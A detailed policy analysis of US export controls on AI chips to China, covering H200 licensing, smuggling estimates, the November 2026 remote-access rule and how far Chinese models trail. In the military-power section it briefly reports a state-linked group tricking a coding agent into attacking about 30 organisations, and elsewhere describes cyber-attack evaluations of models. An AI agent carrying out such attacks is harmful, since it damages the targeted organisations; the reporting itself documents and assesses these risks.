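On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200. Moolenaar (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the decision might give China millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities", and asked for the analysis behind it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case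 review. The regulation's limit on total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000, just above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit products already on sale. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above it.

An exporter may ship a chip to China only if it is already on sale in the United States and the exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. For each product, the total computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military users or weapons work, and must list intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The Chinese customer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

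Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the easier review covers only exports from the United States, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The day after BIS released the rule, the president imposed a 25% tariff (Mayer Brown, 2026), which the government can collect when the chips arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips have to enter the country first.

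Officials justified the change in commercial terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from trying harder to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called that idea a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

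The regulation sets a much looser security standard than Sullivan's. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A narrow American lead or, in theory, a tie would meet that standard.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". According to Shepardson and Freifeld, he also complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. The gap is consistent with an effort to avoid upsetting trade talks, but it doesn't prove there was one.

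The November 2026 rule moved US policy back towards denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions and, unusually, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. According to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, the rule was the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive while facing allegations that included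 an affair with an alleged Chinese spy.

### Licensed chips and delivered chips

BIS approved far more chips than China received. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

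The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Their approval did not necessarily breach the condition on military users, because BIS defines a military user separately from the Pentagon's list, and being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. Someone who thinks the list is accurate will still conclude that BIS applied its test loosely.

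Deliveries were slow. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began to admit H200s under its own import licences, first for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

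According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion at those prices, so Nvidia probably had not yet counted most of them as sales.

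On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason. The H200 policy has been a poor test of how large American sales would affect Chinese AI because most of the chips never reached China.

### Counting chips instead of harms

Some critics object to basing controls on total processing performance (TPP) at all, because it doesn't measure the threats governments fear, new weapons and cyberattacks. The same H100 can help design a drug or a missile, and better software can get more out of a chip without changing its TPP.

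The H20 illustrates the problem. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which makes it poor for training large models. But it can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 suits that work well. The TPP limits did not cover memory speed, even as running models was becoming a larger part of AI progress. Officials have partly accepted this criticism. The letter of April 2025 covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, and the 2026 rule has a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

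Defenders of thresholds reply that officials can measure a chip's speed before export and later check that it is still where it should be, but they cannot tell from the chip which models it will train. A rule based on harm would have to rely on what buyers say about their plans, an approach BIS had found inadequate by 2022.

This is a good reason to regulate something measurable, and critics have not offered a substitute that inspectors could use. But it doesn't show that BIS has picked the right numbers. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to fit under the limits in force at the time. BIS took about a year to restrict the H800 and a year and a half to restrict the H20, so such thresholds work only if officials keep revising them.

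### The case for chip controls in four premises

The official reasons have changed, but a government that wants to withhold chips from China for the sake of security has to believe four things:

1. Compute matters for capability. With fewer or worse chips, Chinese developers and the Chinese military will have less capable AI, or less use of it, than they otherwise would.
2. Rules can deny China that compute, despite smuggling, rented chips abroad and products designed to fit under the limits.
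3. China cannot soon replace what it loses with chips of its own.
4. The security benefits of the resulting delay exceed the costs to American companies, to allies and to relations with China.

If all four are true, the United States should keep the controls. What counts as "soon" depends on whether the government wants to gain time or keep a permanent lead. A government that mainly wants something to trade doesn't need all four to be true, but Beijing has to want the chips enough to offer something in return. The H200s in Hong Kong are a reason to doubt that it does.

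## Does restricting chips hold back Chinese AI?

The first premise is that less compute gives China weaker AI, and that weaker AI makes China less dangerous. A shortage of chips could hurt one of three outcomes and leave the others almost unchanged: the best model a country's developers can train, how many people and automated agents its computers can serve, and what its armed forces can do with AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates the G7 side as dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure. The report can therefore be cited accurately both by critics of the controls, who can point to the rating for models, and by defenders, who can point to the rating for cloud infrastructure.

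### Amodei's argument after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. If a Chinese company could do this so cheaply under export controls, the controls looked pointless. About a week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls more important.

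His argument starts from scaling, meaning that a model trained with more compute does better across a wide range of tasks, other things being equal. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each further 20 percentage points requires a model that costs ten times as much.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone multiplied efficiency by about 1.68 each year. In 2025 he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year.

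Companies put these savings into a more capable model, which is worth much more to them than the savings, so they keep buying chips. Efficiency also multiplies the computing power a country gets from the hardware it already has. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a country with seven times as many chips as its rival still has seven times as much effective compute.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the industry trend. By his account, V3 came close to the performance of American models that were seven to ten months older. Costs were falling fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be weaker by a factor of two in compute, so a training cost one-eighth that of year-old American models would have been on trend. Anthropic's comparable model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The $6 million figure for V3 also left out DeepSeek's research and its other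 training runs. According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many.

The chip count supports only part of Amodei's case. It explains why DeepSeek did well, since the company was not very short of chips. But Amodei also took DeepSeek's mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s as evidence that the controls were "actually working", because without the controls it would have had only the best chips. DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as its American rivals and had not yet faced a severe shortage, so R1 is weak evidence either way about whether the controls worked.

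Amodei expected the real test of the controls to come with AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. He thought such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. If the controls kept millions of chips out of China, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might use them to build better ones. If the controls failed, China could match American AI and, he feared, direct more talent and money to military uses.

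### Can better methods replace chips?

The main objection is that AI progress depends less on hardware than it used to. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that developers can now improve their models through more efficient algorithms, better design and cheaper inference. It credits DeepSeek's success more to better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by computers) than to the most advanced chips. It adds that much of AI's economic benefit will go to whoever gets it into wide use, and that smaller models are often good enough for this. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did not think this was the only explanation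 for the companies' progress.

Amodei answers that American developers can use the same methods. DeepSeek described its methods in a published paper. Efficiency would then help China catch up only if its developers kept finding better methods and kept them secret, or if extra compute stopped making models much better.

Chatham House's argument is stronger where the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. For example, a model might need a certain level of skill to break into poorly defended company networks. Once more efficient methods let Chinese developers reach that level with the chips China has, those companies are at risk even if American models are better. Chip controls can then delay the danger but not prevent it. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, and it doesn't recommend scrapping them. It wants governments to add other limits, such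 as checks on who uses the strongest systems through the cloud.

### China's share of the world's compute

The research organisation Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, put global AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, growing 3.3-fold a year.

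Analysts calculate a chip's "H100-equivalents" by dividing its top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure. The measure understates the H20's usefulness because it leaves out the chip's fast memory.

The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 12% of Stanford's world total. That is close to the share estimated from customs data, although the two estimates are not fully independent.

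The gap is wider between single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than a million. China as a whole has perhaps two million H100-equivalents, spread among many owners. This falls between the two outcomes Amodei imagined, in which China either did or did not get millions of chips.

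These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much delay the shortage should cause. Suppose China has a seventh of America's compute, learns of every new method at the same time, and sees the cost of training a model of a given ability fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed. If China added no chips, better methods would let it match what the United States can do today in about 17 months. If its stock of chips also grew 3.3-fold a year, its effective compute would grow about thirteenfold a year, and the delay would shrink to nine months. The inputs are crude, since the fourfold figure is a guess and no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. Still, the estimate shows how a large gap in hardware can produce a lag of only months. It also suggests that controls do much more if they slow the growth of China's stock than if they only keep it smaller.

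### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. In its data, which include models up to December 2025, American developers built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The evidence for 2026 is patchier. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though the comparison is not between countries. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might reach nine months, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. Both figures lie within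 the range Epoch AI had already recorded, so they don't establish a trend.

Percentage gaps have shrunk more sharply, but they are harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, gives a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in May 2023. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led a public ranking called Arena with 1,503 points, and the best model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had 1,464. Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web describes the lead as less than three percentage points, apparently by dividing 39 by about 1,500, but that percentage means little because the rating's zero point is arbitrary.

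Later reports put the gap even lower. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 6% in June 2026 and 9% in May, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Gaps like these tend to shrink as models approach the top score on a test. A model that answers 95% of the questions correctly is three points behind one that answers 98%, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

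Harder tests separate the models better. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems.

ExploitBench tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage of an attack the model completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. The most serious stage is making the target run code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did it for 20 on average.

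The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, and ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

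The gap on these tests is large, even though a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had topped a global ranking for coding agents only weeks before. But it may overstate the difference attackers would notice, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, a point *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also stresses. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

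Other tests suggest that Chinese developers are also catching up in cybersecurity. The security company Irregular tests models on long, difficult attack scenarios, and at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 has since done the same, although the best closed models remain clearly ahead. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that the British institute found the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

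### Serving users and running agents

AI companies need chips to train models and then, continuously, to serve users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and argued that the lasting American advantage was in total compute. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Chinese models fell slightly short of that forecast, but the argument about compute doesn't depend on it.

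Chinese developers often complain about chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", never money. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that shortages could slow AI adoption by limiting supply or raising costs. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

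The people who make such statements know what their companies need, but they may also cite a chip shortage to excuse falling behind or to ask for state support. DeepSeek's behaviour is better evidence, because a company would not turn away customers just to make a point about export controls. After releasing R1, DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service, presumably because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

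Media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused seem to contradict the claim that China is short of chips. AI Frontiers links the waste partly to state-owned firms that bought chips and managed their data centres badly. Idle chips in a poorly run provincial data centre are of little use to DeepSeek, so some developers can lack chips while others sit unused. In that case, better management would give China more usable compute without new imports.

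China's chip supply does not limit how widely foreigners can use its open-weight models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. But Moonshot and DeepSeek do not necessarily earn anything when others host their models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

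The capacity to run many agents may in turn affect who has the best model. Developers increasingly use AI to help build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many agents on research and test more of their ideas. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats this possibility as central to the debate over controls. If Rhodium Group is right about its importance, China's lag could grow, even though efficiency gains have so far kept the lag to months.

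### What would have happened without the controls

Judging whether the restrictions hold back Chinese AI requires comparing it with how it would have developed if China could have bought all the chips it wanted. None of these measurements makes that comparison, because nobody can observe the unrestricted case.

A small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show that the controls failed. Chinese companies can still use the H800s they bought before the 2023 ban. They also rent chips abroad, and smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute. Distillation lets them learn from American models without matching the hardware behind them. Rules also take time to have an effect, because a company has to buy chips, build a data centre and train a model before anyone can test the result. A model from early 2026 may reflect the rules of 2024 more than current ones. tilmanr and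 Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's "homegrown" capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and similar means. If much of China's progress is derived from the United States, the lag could widen once governments close those routes.

A large gap doesn't show that the controls worked, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Brookings blames the compute shortage on limited capital as well as on export controls. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing also causes part of the shortage. It has told Chinese technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations overseas, according to Tom's Hardware.

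One way to estimate the controls' effect is to ask what would change if the United States lifted them for a particular chip. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent, would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. But at $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would cost $75 billion to $90 billion, well above Alibaba's three-year budget. Beijing would also have to allow the imports, which it has been slow to do. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on the compute the controls withhold than as a forecast of what China would buy.

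AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have made them harder to deploy at scale. Later evidence mostly fits that judgement. A delay of some months in the best models is plausible, but the figures can't show how much of it the controls caused. There is a stronger case that the controls limit how much AI China can run, because the shortage of compute is much larger than the lag in models and developers have had to ration access.

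### From chips to military power

The last step in the premise, that weaker AI means less danger, has the least public evidence. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. This suggests that the military preferred American hardware when it could get it. But the records predate the 2022 controls and leave out secret contracts, so they don't show which chips the military uses now or how many.

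Many military uses need little compute. A drone that recognises vehicles has to run a small model on its own chip. Even a very large model doesn't take many chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight a single copy would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, with a few more for working space. An army could download the model and run it on hardware that fits in one room.

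Cyberattacks can be cheap as well. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British test in which the best public models of early 2026 completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 per attempt. They also describe a real campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work but broke into only a few of the targets. The group used an American model through a commercial service, so chip controls did not affect the attack.

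Other uses grow with the available compute. Intelligence agencies could use more chips to analyse more intercepted calls and satellite images, and a hacking unit could use them to run thousands of agents at once instead of dozens. The quality of the model matters most when each side is trying to find something first, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software. A seven-month lag could be a serious disadvantage in that kind of race, but it would make little difference for a drone that only has to recognise a tank.

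Defenders of the controls therefore usually argue that they slow China down and raise its costs. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) argues that even imperfect controls can keep American technology from high-risk users such as the Chinese army and delay China's progress. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from a US technology policy think tank, accepts a ban on sales to the military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

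The Chinese army can get around ITIF's narrower ban by using civilian chips and downloading civilian models. Its access to civilian technology also weakens the broad controls, because Beijing can give the armed forces first claim on whatever compute the country has. Five percent of two million H100-equivalents would be 100,000, more than at Huawei's entire site in Inner Mongolia. Chinese companies and their customers would feel a shortage long before the army did.

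## Can the chip rules be enforced?

The second premise behind chip controls is that rules can keep compute away from China. Chinese companies get access to restricted chips in two main ways: smugglers divert chips to China through third countries, and the companies rent chips in foreign data centres. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

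### Smuggling and renting

A diversion usually starts with what looks like an ordinary sale, in which a little-known company outside China orders servers for a local data centre. Someone then sends the servers on to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces this route, including the shell companies and false paperwork, through four federal cases since 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

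In a larger case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American maker of AI servers, with smuggling servers to China. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, a Bangkok firm received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A supplier could have noticed the mismatch before shipping.

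Some chips change hands several times. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, some banned Nvidia servers went from a subsidiary of an online alcohol seller to a drone distributor, which rents them to Moonshot AI inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Renting a chip abroad requires no false paperwork, because export rules apply when something crosses a border and a rented chip stays where it is. A developer in Beijing can send data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it. In January 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. BIS formed that view years before anyone trained a large language model. The United States still has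 more control over rented chips than smuggled ones, because officials can press the operator to cut a customer off.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has a full count of smuggled chips, and the estimates use very different methods. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, based its June 2025 estimate on press reports and other public evidence. The Financial Times examined documents and spoke to people familiar with the deals, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases in indictments and investigative reporting, then adjusts for undetected smuggling.

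Others look for gaps in trade and production data. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, finds more chips leaving the supply chain than it can locate in data centres outside China. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) expresses this gap as the electric power the chips need. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds a dollar figure from public trade statistics.

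| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
| Financial Times, via Quartz | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion of chips |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | About $3 billion, through Malaysia only |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
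| Patel and colleagues | Up to November 2026 | Chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | At least $11 billion |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and use different units. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. If many of the chips are newer and do more computing per watt, the total would be equivalent to more H100s. The 1.1 million figure is well above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of another year.

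The larger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, and any higher figure is inferred. It estimates that this documented amount equals roughly a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. On that basis, smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

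Gaps in trade data can suggest smuggling, but they can also have innocent causes. SemiAnalysis reports that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. SemiAnalysis's best evidence is that shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers. But its $11 billion total also includes direct imports into China, some of which could be licensed H200s.

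Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 4% of the world's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The phrase is therefore defensible as a description of Nvidia's sales, but misleading about China's supply, a third of which is smuggled chips.

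Amodei had doubted that smugglers could hide $10 billion of trade. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, smugglers moved close to that amount in 2026. The trade appears in public statistics, but for most of the year that visibility made little difference.

Smuggling still falls far short of demand. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the controls were keeping a good deal of compute out of China.

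### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The rental business was generally legal. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

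The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to a timeline in AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and American and Singaporean officials made an on-site check in June. Late that year, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there.

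The Justice Department then asked Commerce for the case and opened a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026. BIS filed the listing on 23 November, 17 months after the on-site check. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that the filing came hours after Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive.

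The listing covers Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They now need a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. BIS can list a company on risk alone, so it did not need to wait for proof, though prosecutors may have wanted to avoid alerting suspects. The listing blocks new purchases but does not affect the chips Megaspeed already has.

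### The rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, in any country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule does not define renting as an export.

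Compute counts as significant when its combined total processing performance (TPP) is above 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without crossing the limit. That is a little over a third of the size of the cluster DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which had 2,048 H800s, chips with nearly the same processing power as H100s.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share work and data as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. But a Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. This setup would be awkward for training a large model but adequate for running one to answer users' questions.

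BIS justifies the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand by citing a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". As recently as May, BIS had issued guidance that bona fide operators who followed the rules did not have to stop (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

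The rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. No chip leaves the country, so export licensing doesn't apply. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let BIS control remote access directly, but it had not become law by early December.

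### First effects and objections

Large companies reacted within days. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. This is the best evidence so far that the rules can block access to compute, though the halt also affects customers with no ties to China.

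Malaysia has the most to lose. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, some of it dependent on Chinese demand. The government first told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere.

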